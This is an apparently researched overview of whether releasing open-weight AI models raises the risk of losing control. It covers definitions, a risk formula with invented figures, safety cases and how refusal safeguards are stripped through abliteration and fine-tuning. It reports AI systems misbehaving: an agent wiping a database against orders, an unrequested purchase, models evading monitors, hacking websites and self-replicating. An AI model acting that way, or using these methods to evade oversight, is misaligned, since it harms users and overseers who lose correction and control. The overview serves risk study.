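# Open-weight AI models and the risk of losing control

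## What open-weight release and loss of control mean

An open-weight AI model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. Weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how a model turns an input into an output. Loss of control occurs when an AI system acts outside effective human direction and people find it hard or impossible to restore that direction. A developer who publishes a model's weights gives up most of its say over how others use the model. Researchers disagree about how much this adds to the risk of losing control.

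A developer may run one copy of a model on its own servers. Customers send it requests over the internet, filters screen the requests and answers, and staff watch for suspicious activity. This copy can act only through tools the developer has connected to it, and the developer can alter it or switch it off at any time. A stranger may have downloaded a second copy, retrained it until it no longer refuses harmful requests, and given it full access to a server, where it can run programs, change files and contact other machines. The developer does not know this copy exists. Any tests the developer ran before publication were on the first copy, and it is unclear how far the results hold for the second.

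### From closed to open

Publishing a model's weights is one of several ways to release it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review that more than 100 experts helped to produce, describes seven levels of access. Outsiders cannot use the most closed models, such as Google's Flamingo, at all. At the second level, people can use a model only through an application, as with the image generator Midjourney. At the third, programmers can call the model from their own software through an API (a programming interface), as with Anthropic's Claude 4. At the fourth, customers can also fine-tune the model through the API, which means training it further on a smaller set of data, while the weights stay on the developer's machines. At the fifth, anyone can download the weights, as with Meta's Llama 4 and DeepSeek's R1. The last two levels add the training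 data and the code, one with restrictions on use and the other without.

"Open source" is a common but usually inaccurate label for models like Llama, because most developers who publish weights keep the training data and training code private, and some attach restrictive licences. The distinction matters little for loss of control, since the weights alone are enough to run and change a model. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, places the critical boundary at the public release of the weights. Until then, a developer can update filters, revoke access, monitor use or shut the system down, but it can do none of these things to a copy that someone else holds.

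Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, list five properties that set open-weight models apart:

- More people have access. A developer may limit who can download a model, but such limits are hard to enforce, as Meta found with its first LLaMA model in March 2023.
- Users can customise the model much further, for example by fine-tuning it, compressing it or cutting parts out of it.
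- Users can run the model on their own hardware, so that sensitive data need not go to the developer.
- The developer cannot withdraw the model once others hold copies.
- The developer cannot, by default, see or moderate what people do with it.

Most of these are differences of degree. A customer who fine-tunes a closed model through an API can also weaken its safeguards. Companies that rent out computing power for open-weight models know which models they are running, and a developer could work with them to monitor use. Being free to download also doesn't make a model usable by everyone. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out that the largest open-weight models need so much computing power and expertise that the risk of deliberate abuse comes mainly from well-resourced groups.

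A developer can release a closed model's weights later but cannot withdraw an open-weight model once others have copies. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two OpenAI models. After OpenAI updated its closed model GPT-4o in April 2025, outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to an earlier version. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than three million times a month from the hosting site Hugging Face. A hosting site can delete its own copy of a model, which deters casual users, but the copies on other people's machines remain.

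Many safety researchers want open weights because of the same properties that worry them. Some research on how models work internally requires direct access to the parameters, and outsiders can check a developer's claims far more thoroughly when they have the model. Hospitals can keep patient data on their own premises, and speakers of less common languages can adapt a model that wasn't built for them. But *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes that a downloader can also embed the model in an autonomous agent with access to tools, without the developer's cooperation or knowledge. An agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps, and most accounts of losing control concern agents.

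### What counts as losing control

Loss of control has no agreed definition, and the main definitions differ most over whether people can get control back. The 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* required "no clear path to regaining control". The 2026 edition describes systems that operate outside anyone's control, where regaining it is "either extremely costly or impossible". The European Commission's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the research centre CSET describes as a voluntary tool to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act, has no condition about recovery. It describes the risk as "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model".

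Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, discuss a case that the two definitions classify differently. A coding agent recently wiped a company's entire production database after its user had told it to change nothing. Read literally, the Commission's definition covers this case because the user had failed to direct the system reliably, but the 2025 report's definition does not, because the user had no trouble regaining control. Stix and colleagues doubt that the Commission meant to include such cases. The Code treats loss of control as a "systemic risk", a category that requires a significant impact on the EU market and the potential to spread widely, and the loss of one database meets neither requirement. This is a reasonable reading of the Commission's intention, though the definition itself would allow the wider one. The report's newer wording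 makes clear that a disaster people could end only at enormous expense counts as loss of control, which the older wording left in doubt.

The phrase "shut down a model" is also hard to apply to open-weight models, because a published model exists in a great many copies. Each operator (the person or organisation that runs a copy) can normally stop its own, but nobody can stop all of them. It makes more sense to apply the definition of loss of control to a running system, meaning a particular copy or group of copies with its tools and permissions. Control over that system is lost when neither the operator nor anyone else can direct or stop it, except perhaps at very great cost. If the definition applied to every copy together, every open-weight release would count as a loss of control, regardless of any evidence about how AI systems behave.

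All of this concerns what Bengio and colleagues call active loss of control, in which a system's actions undermine human oversight. They distinguish it from passive loss of control, in which people rely on AI for so many decisions that they no longer direct events.

Stix and colleagues divide active loss of control into three degrees. "Deviation" covers events that cause some harm or inconvenience and are fairly easy to contain. Besides the deleted database, they cite a case in which OpenAI's agent Operator made a purchase when its user had asked it only to find the cheapest option. "Bounded" loss of control covers events that do great damage and are difficult, but possible, to contain. Their example is a published scenario in which an AI system locks administrators out of critical infrastructure. Hospitals and ports slow drastically. People take the affected systems offline, but the AI resists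 removal and recovery takes a long time. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as an event can be, with human extinction as the main example.

The three degrees come from a review of 130 works, in which Stix and colleagues found 40 scenarios of loss of control. Only 12 were concrete enough for an estimate of economic damage. Of these, eight were bounded and four were strict. None was a deviation, so the researchers do not count deviations as loss of control. They set the lower boundary at about $1.4 billion in damage, a threshold they adapted from a 2011 United States government risk assessment.

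The scheme is useful as a vocabulary, but its measurements are rough. It is supposed to rank events by severity (how many people an event harms and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt). Because the scenarios gave so little detail, Stix and colleagues used the same estimate of economic damage for both. Their chart therefore has no place for a system that does little damage but is nearly impossible to stop. Open-weight release could produce such a system because nobody can recall the copies, which affects persistence much more directly than severity.

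### Loss of control and misuse

Misuse means using an AI system to cause harm intentionally. Most research on open-weight models is about misuse. Kapoor and colleagues built their risk assessment method for "intentional misuse", and Zhang considers only weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks. Tse and colleagues also cover accidents, but leave out loss of control because they see "no substantial evidence" that open release makes it worse than closed release does.

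Tse and colleagues present this exclusion as a judgement on the current evidence and promise to add loss of control if new evidence calls for it. But few researchers have looked, so the lack of evidence is only a weak reason to think there is no effect. Z.ai, a Chinese company and one of the two organisations behind the framework, also publishes open models. The framework's own list of accidents includes a flaw that bears directly on loss of control. If a widely used open model can game the monitoring meant to catch it, every product built on that model may inherit the ability. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) adds that well-meaning users can accidentally weaken a model's safety training when they fine-tune it.

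Misuse depends on what a person intended, while loss of control depends on whether anyone can still direct or stop the system, so a single event can be both or neither.

Suppose an operator orders an agent to copy itself onto other people's computers to steal from them, and later finds that the copies no longer respond. This begins as misuse and becomes loss of control. Stix and colleagues would have trouble classifying it, because they consider only malfunctions as causes of loss of control, and this agent did as its operator told it. Bengio and colleagues' account covers it, since they accept that a system can undermine human control because someone designed or instructed it to. The broader view is better here because whoever has to shut the copies down faces the same task whether an order or a fault started the spread.

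The case has also become less remote. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) reports tests at Anthropic of whether models could copy themselves onto cheap internet-connected devices, such as television boxes. In simplified tests, GLM-5.2 and stronger models could carry out the whole process. Small models could do many of the single steps but made mistakes when combining them. Zhou and Freeman expect small models to catch up by the end of 2026. A self-replicating system of this kind might spread slowly, doubling over a period of days, but no one, including the person who started it, could switch it off from a central point.

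Suppose a careless operator tells an agent to look for security holes in the company's network and gives it far more access than the job needs. The agent gets into a supplier's system and deletes records there, and the operator notices and ends the program. This is a deviation that harms someone outside the company. It is not misuse, because the operator intended no harm, and it is not loss of control, because the operator was able to stop the agent. It would be loss of control if the agent had installed itself on the supplier's machines and kept running there.

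*Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) similarly distinguishes full escape from other rogue activity. AI systems have already broken into computers without authorisation and broken out of the environments meant to contain them. Sourbut's running example is a 2026 attack on Hugging Face. Full escape was still hypothetical in October 2026. Real damage to outsiders therefore does not prove that control has been lost, although each such incident gives some idea of what an escaping system could do.

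People may also give up control on purpose. In 2023 a user set up ChaosGPT, which the technology news site The Decoder described as a modified version of Auto-GPT, a program that lets a language model work through a task step by step. ChaosGPT could browse the web, save files, run code and message other AI agents. The user told it to act as a power-hungry AI, with goals that included destroying humanity and becoming immortal, and ran it in a "continuous mode" that might never stop. According to BGR's *AI Bot Tweets Out Plan To 'Eliminate' Humanity*, it began contacting other AI systems to form an alliance against humanity.

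If the user was serious, this was attempted misuse, though it may have been an experiment or a joke. It was not loss of control, because the user had stopped directing the individual steps but could still close the program. ChaosGPT was not an open-weight case either. It ran on GPT-3.5, a closed model, through OpenAI's API, so OpenAI could also have stopped it by cutting off the account. That would not have been possible with an open-weight model on the user's own computer. The episode mainly shows that at least one person was willing to give an AI system such goals and let it run. Bengio and colleagues mention other possible motives for weakening human control, including emotional attachment to AI systems and a belief that they should be freer, but consider it very uncertain how common such motives are.

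### The argument in outline

The case for thinking that open-weight release raises the risk of losing control rests on four premises and a conclusion:

1. Anyone who holds a model's weights can remove its safeguards, both those that the developer trained into the model and the filters around it.
2. Further training can change what the model does, including what it is inclined to do and what it is able to do.
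3. Whoever runs the model can grant it broad permissions, such as the right to spend money or change files without asking. (Stix and colleagues treat permissions, together with a system's use and its access to resources, as conditions for loss of control that lie outside the model.)
4. Nobody can recall the copies.
5. Therefore the risk that the released model escapes human control is higher than the developer's own tests suggest.

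The conclusion is only that the tests underestimate the risk, which could still be large or tiny. The premises also cover only what people *can* do. The risk rises only if some operators actually do these things and the model is capable enough to then escape their control. A weak model with no safeguards and full access to a server may delete files, but it will not evade a determined effort to switch it off.

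The size of the gap also depends on the tests. Before publishing its gpt-oss models, OpenAI tested versions that it had fine-tuned for harm, and reported that they stayed below its thresholds for high capability. Such tests help to meet the first two premises but do less for the third, because a developer cannot test every combination of tools and permissions that strangers might choose.

The main reply to the argument is that a release adds little to the danger, because comparable models are already in circulation and closed developers run more capable ones.

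## How a loss-of-control estimate is built, and which parts a release changes

A developer has to argue from test results to the conclusion that a model is safe, and researchers call this argument a safety case. *Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) describes four grounds it can rest on. The first three are that the system lacks the ability to cause a catastrophe (inability), that it would not cause one even if it could (trustworthiness), and that restrictions would stop it (control). The fourth is that a credible AI adviser vouches for the system (deference), but Clymer and colleagues thought no AI was yet credible enough for that.

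### What remains of a safety argument after release

The argument that a model lacks dangerous capabilities holds up best after its weights are published, because moving the model to someone else's computer doesn't add capabilities. But other people can train the model further and connect it to better tools, so the developer has to show that improved versions would also lack those capabilities. This has to remain true for years, because copies of the model will still exist when better tools arrive.

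It is getting harder to argue that any leading model is unable to escape human control. *Best Practices for Mitigating AI Loss-of-Control Risk*, an informal literature review by miclchen, reports that METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, relied mainly on this argument when it assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The model succeeded half the time on tasks that take a person about 2 hours 40 minutes, well short of what it would need to copy itself and survive on its own. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, reached 12 hours on the same measure. By August, Anthropic was less confident in its assessment of an unreleased model because its most concrete tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities", as Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

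Trustworthiness holds only in part after a release. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) describes it as the claim that a system reliably behaves as intended under the deployment conditions that the safety case specifies. Someone who downloads the model and uses it unchanged for ordinary purposes may stay close to those conditions. But retraining may change the model's inclinations, and the developer never examined the retrained version.

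A release weakens control the most, because control depends on restrictions that the developer imposes. OpenAI, for example, monitors the coding agents its own staff use. As miclchen describes it, a second model reviews each session within 30 minutes of its end, and less than 0.1% of the coding traffic goes unreviewed. Downloaded weights don't come with this monitoring. An operator can build its own, and a careful company will, but its safety argument then covers only its own machines.

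This matters more as models improve. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicted that early safety cases would rely on inability and that later ones would need other grounds. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* predicts that control arguments will eventually fail too, once a system's abilities are comparable to those of human experts. When a closed model becomes too capable for the inability argument, its developer can rely on control for a while as methods for establishing trustworthiness improve. When the inability argument fails for an open-weight model, its developer can argue only that the model is trustworthy, and a downloader can make it untrustworthy.

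### A simple decomposition

It's possible to turn these grounds into a rough formula. Take one deployment of a model that is capable enough to escape control, so that inability no longer protects anyone. The chance *p* that this deployment ends in loss of control is

p = a × b × c

where *a* is the chance that the model pursues a course nobody intended, *b* is the chance that its permissions then suffice for serious harm, and *c* is the chance that nobody stops it in time. Trustworthiness arguments try to show that *a* is small. Control arguments try to show that *b* and *c* are small. The formula is correct as long as *b* means the chance given that the model has gone off course, and *c* the chance given both of the earlier conditions.

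For a number of independent deployments, N, the chance of at least one loss of control is

P = 1 − Π(1 − p)

The symbol Π means multiplying the terms for all N deployments together. Each term, 1 − p, is the chance that a deployment goes well, so the product is the chance that they all do. The sum of the *p*s is the expected number of events. When that sum is far below 1, P is almost equal to it.

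Publishing the weights can change every quantity in the formula. Retraining can change *a*, operators choose the permissions that affect *b*, and *c* depends on whether the operator is monitoring the model, because the developer no longer can. N may rise or fall.

This example uses invented numbers to show how the formula behaves. A closed model and an open-weight model each have 1,000 deployments. Of the open-weight deployments, 900 are ordinary and 100 belong to people who have modified the model and run it with broad permissions and little supervision.

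| Deployments | Number | a | b | c | p for each | Expected events |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.0000001 | 0.0001 |
| Open, ordinary | 900 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.0000005 | 0.00045 |
| Open, modified | 100 | 0.005 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.00025 | 0.025 |

The closed model has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of at least one loss of control. The open-weight model's chance is about 1 in 40, or 250 times as high. The 100 modified deployments account for 98% of that chance, and any one of them carries more risk than all 1,000 closed deployments combined.

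The modified deployments account for most of the estimated risk because all three factors are higher. Compared with a closed deployment, *a* is 5 times as high, *b* 10 times and *c* 50 times, so *p* is 2,500 times as high. If the same 100 people had retrained the model but otherwise run it as ordinary operators do, they would have added only 0.00025, less than the ordinary copies add.

Much therefore depends on whether the people who modify models also give them broad permissions and leave them unattended. Some surely do not. A novelist who removes a model's refusals to get darker dialogue may run it as a plain chatbot with no tools, so *b* is close to zero. Estimating the risk for a real release would require knowing how many modified copies are like the novelist's and how many are agents with access to a server.

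A developer who estimated risk from typical use would miss most of it. Across the 1,000 open deployments, the average values of *a*, *b* and *c* are 0.0014, 0.019 and 0.095. Multiplying these together and then by 1,000 gives about 0.0025 expected events, a tenth of the correct figure.

### Copies that fail together

The formula for P assumes that deployments are independent, but copies of a model share weights and may share flaws, which can lead to what Tse and colleagues call "correlated and cascading failures".

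Suppose the 100 modified copies all descend from one retrained version, and the flaw is in all of them or in none. The chance that the flaw is present is 0.005. If it is, each copy has a 0.05 chance (0.1 × 0.5) of leading to loss of control, and at least one of the hundred almost certainly will. The chance of at least one event is therefore about 0.005, a fifth of the earlier figure. The expected number of events is still 0.025, because if the flaw is present, it leads to about five events on average.

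Five events at once are worse than five spread over several years if responders can handle only one at a time, or if the first would have served as a warning. If the harms simply add up, the timing makes no difference.

Copies of a closed model share weights too. This hardly matters in the example, because *b* and *c* are so low that even a thousand flawed copies would probably cause no event, and the chance stays near 1 in 10,000. By this measure, the open-weight model then looks about 55 times as risky as the closed one, down from 250 times. A closed developer that sees a first failure can also repair every copy. Tse and colleagues point out that a repair to an open-weight model works only where downstream developers choose to adopt it.

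A real model would fall between full independence and a single shared flaw, because people modify models in different ways.

The factors within a single deployment can also depend on each other. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop of 22 experts, found that most current risk models assume independent parameters and called this assumption "rarely justified". An AI model that is good at one step of an attack tends to be good at the others. Modelling the links is laborious, because a risk model with 5 parameters has 10 pairs that might be related and one with 10 parameters has 45.

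For loss of control, the most important link is probably between *a* and *c*, because a model that hides that it has gone off course is harder to catch than one that shows it. A developer who estimates *c* from how often monitoring catches the obvious cases will get too low a value for the hidden ones.

### Published attempts at an estimate

In *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also multiply three factors, which they call misaligned motive, harm-enabling capability and monitoring evasion. They scored 13 models on 29 tests of traits such as self-preservation, hacking skill and deception. Ten of the models were open, including five from Alibaba's Qwen family, and three were closed. The combined scores ranged from 0.06 to 0.17.

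To test whether the scores predict failures, the researchers ran each model through 400 simulated cases, such as one in which an agent short of memory might shut down a competing program. Another model, GPT-4.1, reviewed the record of each run. A run counted as a failure only if the agent completed the harmful objective and the reviewer missed it. Models with higher scores failed more often. The correlation was 0.84 between a model's score and its average failure rate, but 0.57 for individual pairings of a model and a scenario, so the score is much better for ranking models than for predicting what one will do in a given situation. Capability alone did not explain the differences, since Gemini 3 Pro failed more often than GPT-5.2 despite performing similarly on the capability tests.

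A score of 0.17 does not mean a 17% chance of losing control, because it isn't tied to any period of time or number of deployments. Some of the scenarios also include instructions to misbehave. In one, an agent that analyses malware has instructions to keep a hidden copy of the dangerous code. An agent that complies is obeying a bad operator, which is a different problem from having inclinations of its own, though anyone who runs an open-weight model can write such instructions.

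The larger limitation for open-weight models is that the scores describe the model but not its operator. Every model faced the same reviewer, and the test environment supplied the tools. This makes the comparison fair, but it holds constant the permissions in *b* and the supervision in *c*, which vary most after a release. Huang and colleagues included open models but did not examine how openness affects the risk, and they mostly tested the models as their developers had published them.

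Their results suggest that a score belongs to one version of a model in one setting. Fine-tuning Qwen3.5-27B against its worst traits lowered its failure rate from 0.32 to 0.25, and telling the reviewer which tricks the model was prone to brought it down to 0.22. Turning on step-by-step reasoning raised the scores for misaligned motive by 18% to 33% in the Qwen models tested both ways. The researchers did not try to make a model worse by fine-tuning, which would be the experiment most relevant to open weights.

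Anthropic's August 2026 risk report has a similar structure but uses ratings instead of numbers. It divides the risk from misalignment into types, such as misalignment the company knows about and misalignment that might appear only in certain contexts. For each type, the risk is the probability that it occurs, times the expected harm if it does, times the fraction of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, calls this an accounting identity, true by definition and useful only to someone who can measure the parts. Anthropic rated the overall risk "low".

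Anthropic's earlier verdicts were slightly more reassuring. In October 2025, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) found a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that misaligned actions by the company's deployed models would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. The *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 used nearly the same wording in 2026. Because the verdicts give no numbers, readers can't tell how much the risk rose between "very low" and "low", or whether the change reflects only greater uncertainty. When METR (2026) reviewed the Opus 4.6 report, it agreed with the verdict but found several of the supporting claims weak. It added that it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. The developer of an open-weight model can gather that kind of evidence only after releasing the weights, when the decision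 can no longer be reversed.

Two of the August report's arguments would fail if Anthropic published the weights. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a summary on the forum LessWrong, sets out the first. A misaligned model would probably make many harmful attempts, many of them where Anthropic is monitoring, so the company would detect at least one and fix the problem. This argument depends on one organisation seeing a large share of what the model does and being able to change every copy. If the attempts were spread across computers run by unconnected operators, nobody would see the pattern, because each operator might see only one odd failure.

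The second argument concerns people who might make a model misaligned on purpose. Anthropic considers this risk low because few people would want to do it and anyone who tried would have to evade its monitoring. With published weights there is no monitoring to evade, so the argument rests only on how few people would want to do it.

Anthropic's monitoring of its own models is imperfect. Mowshowitz notes that models in one of Anthropic's evaluations had unintended internet access 141,006 times, including three cases in which they hacked real websites, and that the company noticed only in a later review. He also rejects Anthropic's claim that it would be "somewhat likely" to prevent harm from widespread misalignment it did not know about, since a company is unlikely to have guarded against something it failed to detect. The formula's *c* of 0.01 for the closed model may therefore be too low,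 and a higher value would narrow the gap between closed and open models.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) also examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, to assess whether agents working inside those companies had the means, motive and opportunity to start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly could have started small ones but could not have made them very robust. METR gave no probability, and its assessment concerned agents inside companies, where someone at least intends to watch them.

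### Why there is no number for open-weight models

Researchers have begun to put numbers on the risk of misuse. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray and colleagues (2025) break a harmful scenario into steps and ask experts how much an AI model of a given ability would raise the chance of success at each. The experts make their estimates alone, then discuss and revise them. Barrett and colleagues (2025) apply the method to cyberattacks in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. They multiply the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage in dollars.

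Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, considered the same approach for loss of control and concluded that it fails at every stage. Loss of control has no equivalent of cybersecurity's established catalogue of the steps in an attack. Cybersecurity also has decades of data on real attacks, whereas no catastrophic loss of control has occurred from which to calculate a rate. Tests of what models are inclined to do are too immature to supply reliable inputs. They used qualitative methods instead and applied them to coding agents inside an AI company, not to open-weight models.

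Estimates have to rely more on expert judgement where data are missing. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) notes that American nuclear regulators use it successfully. But nuclear experts can draw on well-understood components and records of past faults. Touzet and colleagues (2025) caution in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* that AI experts may give too much weight to a recent dramatic failure or a much-discussed theory. There is also no record of outcomes to check their judgements against.

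Stix and colleagues decline to estimate the risk, though they argue that society is very unlikely to avoid a loss-of-control threat forever. The formula for P gives some support to that view. If *p* never falls below some fixed level above zero, however low, P approaches certainty as deployments accumulate. But better safeguards could keep lowering *p*, in which case P would not necessarily approach certainty.

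The 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* called the probability of loss of control "particularly contested" and listed analysis of the capabilities it would require among the main gaps in the evidence. The 2026 edition says that current tests don't reliably show what models can do or how they tend to behave. Estimating the risk for open-weight models is harder still, because research tends to treat open weights and loss of control separately. For example, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* discusses open weights mainly as a misuse problem, and loss of control under a heading about companies that automate their own AI development. Tse and colleagues adapt risk assessment to open weights but leave out loss of control. None of the estimates described above has a separate term for what outsiders do with published weights.

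A formula with poor inputs can still help to rank the sources of risk. Experts at a workshop described by Jackson and colleagues thought that two risk models could disagree widely about the total damage and still be useful if they agreed on which countermeasures work best. In the example, the modified copies remain the largest source of risk unless the invented figures overstate their contribution by a factor of more than 55. That margin is wide, but it would disappear if four uncertain quantities (the number of such copies and their values of *a*, *b* and *c*) were each too high by a factor of three. The developer cannot observe any of the four after release, but before release it can test how much effort it takes to turn an ordinary copy into a modified one.

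## Removing a model's safeguards

Removing most of the safeguards in use today from an open-weight model takes between a few minutes and a day on a small amount of hardware, and many people can skip this work by downloading a copy that someone else has already modified. It is less clear how much this adds to the risk of losing control, because developers designed most of these safeguards to stop people from misusing the model.

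### Safeguards around the model and inside it

*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) sorts safeguards into four kinds, which differ in how much control a developer needs over the environment the model runs in.

| Kind of safeguard | Example | In a downloaded copy |
|---|---|---|
| Limiting what the model can do | Leaving texts about biological weapons out of the training data | Present, until further training supplies the missing knowledge |
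| Training how the model behaves | Teaching the model to refuse harmful requests | Present, until someone removes it |
| Controlling the model from outside | Filters on requests and answers, monitoring | Absent, unless the operator installs it |
| Restricting access | Banning an account, withdrawing the model | Not possible |

A downloaded copy of a model doesn't include the developer's filters and monitoring, so the downloader doesn't have to remove them. A developer can publish a filter alongside the weights, but anyone running the model can leave it out.

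*Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, an overview by the UK AI Security Institute, the government's AI testing body, still counts such add-ons as useful. They protect against accidents and unsophisticated misuse, and other developers can build them into their products. They may be worth more against loss of control than against misuse, because a company that runs a coding agent has good reason to keep a working monitor that comes with the model, while a person who wants help with a weapon will switch the filter off.

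### Why trained refusals are shallow

A language model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, the long first phase in which it learns to predict text. Refusal training comes later and teaches the model to decline certain requests. Researchers call its effect superficial because it changes whether the model shows an ability but doesn't remove the ability. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes an earlier study that compared fine-tuning in general to a thin "wrapper" around largely unchanged capabilities.

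Arditi and colleagues found in 2024 that refusal in open-weight chat models depends largely on a single direction in a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. Someone who can edit the weights can suppress that direction without further training. Hobbyists call this "abliteration", and it has become a common way to make "uncensored" models.

Dombrowski and colleagues at FAR.AI, a non-profit research group, studied Meta's Llama 3 models, in five sizes from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models. They used harmless multiple-choice questions to measure the models' knowledge of subjects related to weapons and hacking, and about 1,100 openly harmful requests to measure how often the models complied. Most of the original Llama models complied with fewer than 5% of the harmful requests about biology, while versions without safeguards complied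 with up to 95%. Removing the safeguards hardly changed the models' knowledge. With or without them, accuracy on the biology questions ranged from about 55% for the smallest Llama model to about 85% for the largest.

The researchers then multiplied accuracy by compliance to estimate each model's "effective dangerous capabilities". Nearly all the original Llama models scored below 0.05 regardless of size, because the larger ones were more accurate but still refused. After the refusals were removed, the score rose with size. If two such models both comply 95% of the time, one with 55% accuracy scores 0.52 and one with 85% accuracy scores 0.81. A developer who tests only the safeguarded versions will therefore see no difference between a small model and a large one, although the large one is more dangerous once its safeguards are removed.

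The rising trend is more reliable than the scores. Each question had four answer options, so a model that complied 95% of the time and chose answers at random would still score about 0.24. However, the trend comes from only two model families, neither recent.

Removing refusals can make a model's other answers worse. When the researchers fine-tuned Llama models to comply, an AI judge typically rated their answers to harmless trivia questions 10 to 30 percentage points worse, though the loss was smaller in larger models. Models whose refusals were removed by directly editing the weights answered about as well as the originals.

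### Stripped models in tests and in circulation

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a wider comparison led by the University of Waterloo and FAR.AI, tested 21 open-weight models against nine kinds of tampering. The models came from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families and had at most 8 billion parameters. Five were Llama variants that other researchers had hardened against tampering.

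For each model and kind of tampering, the team tried 40 settings. It kept the one that made the model most harmful without lowering its score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning by more than a tenth. Without this limit, the team could have counted a model as dangerous even though tampering had ruined its general abilities. When the researchers dropped the limit, one Qwen model became highly compliant, but its general score fell from 59% to 18%.

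The harmfulness score runs from 0 to 1 and reflects whether the model complies with a harmful request and how specific and convincing its answer is. Each of the 21 models, including the five hardened ones, reached at least 0.74 under some form of tampering. The undefended models with 7 or 8 billion parameters reached 0.86 to 0.90. Mistral's 7-billion-parameter chat model scored 0.64 before any tampering, so it had few safeguards to remove. Even fine-tuning on harmless data made models more likely to answer harmful requests.

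These are small models by current standards. The team also ran a few tests on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, and found their safeguards about as easy to remove as those of smaller models in the same families. But Moonshot's Kimi K3, an open-weight model from 2026, has nearly 3 trillion parameters, and fine-tuning a model that large takes far more hardware and skill.

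That expense limits how many people can strip the safeguards from the largest models, but Tse and colleagues point out that a professional team can do it once and publish the modified model for ordinary users to download. Many people already publish such models. In the talk *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, MIT researcher Casper (2025) reports that searching Hugging Face for "uncensored" or "abliterated" turned up some 7,000 models that people had explicitly modified to have no safeguards.

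The figure is rough. It counts models by what their makers call them, so it misses any that people keep private or publish under another name, and it may include some that are mislabeled. It also dates from November 2025 and doesn't measure how many people use each model or how many models run as agents with broad permissions. Still, it shows that removing safeguards is an ordinary hobby and that a developer should expect copies of any popular release with the safeguards removed.

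Closed models can be cheap to break as well. Sirisha Rambhatla, who co-led the 21-model study, says in the University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models* that the weaknesses may not be unique to open models. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026) tested how much an attacker would have to spend to get four leading models to help reliably with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Breaking the safeguards of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro cost under $300 each, while those of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held.

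Getting a harmful answer from a closed model is not always harder than getting one from an open model, but the developer of a closed model can respond afterwards by closing the loophole for everyone and banning the account. The developer of an open model cannot restore safeguards that someone has removed from a copy on their own computer.

For some tasks, a model may have no effective safeguards to remove. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that British and American government agencies tested Kimi K3 and found that its safeguards did not prevent it from attempting to develop exploits (programs that take advantage of software flaws) or carry out offensive cyber operations.

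### Safeguards meant to last

Researchers have tried two main ways of making safeguards survive tampering. One is to train the finished model so that it is harder to change with later fine-tuning. The other is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start.

The first approach has mostly failed. Researchers measure tamper resistance partly in steps, each a single small adjustment of the weights. Casper and colleagues note that developers of defences often report that they withstand thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training examples. When other researchers test the defences, the best last only several hundred steps. The UK AI Security Institute says an attacker needs only dozens of examples and a matter of minutes. Some methods try to make a model forget dangerous knowledge instead of refusing to share it, but according to Tse and colleagues, fine-tuning on as few as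 ten unrelated examples has brought the knowledge back.

Hossain and colleagues rebuilt seven defences against tampering and applied each to three models. None withstood full-strength tampering. Two of them cut the general scores of Llama models from 38–46% to 7–9%, and tampering still made those models harmful. Results were better against a weaker attack that used few steps and little harmful data. One carefully adjusted defence lowered the harmfulness of a Qwen model under this attack from 0.56 to 0.07, though it did much less for a Llama model. Defences like this may have some value against mild or accidental tampering, even if a determined person can defeat them.

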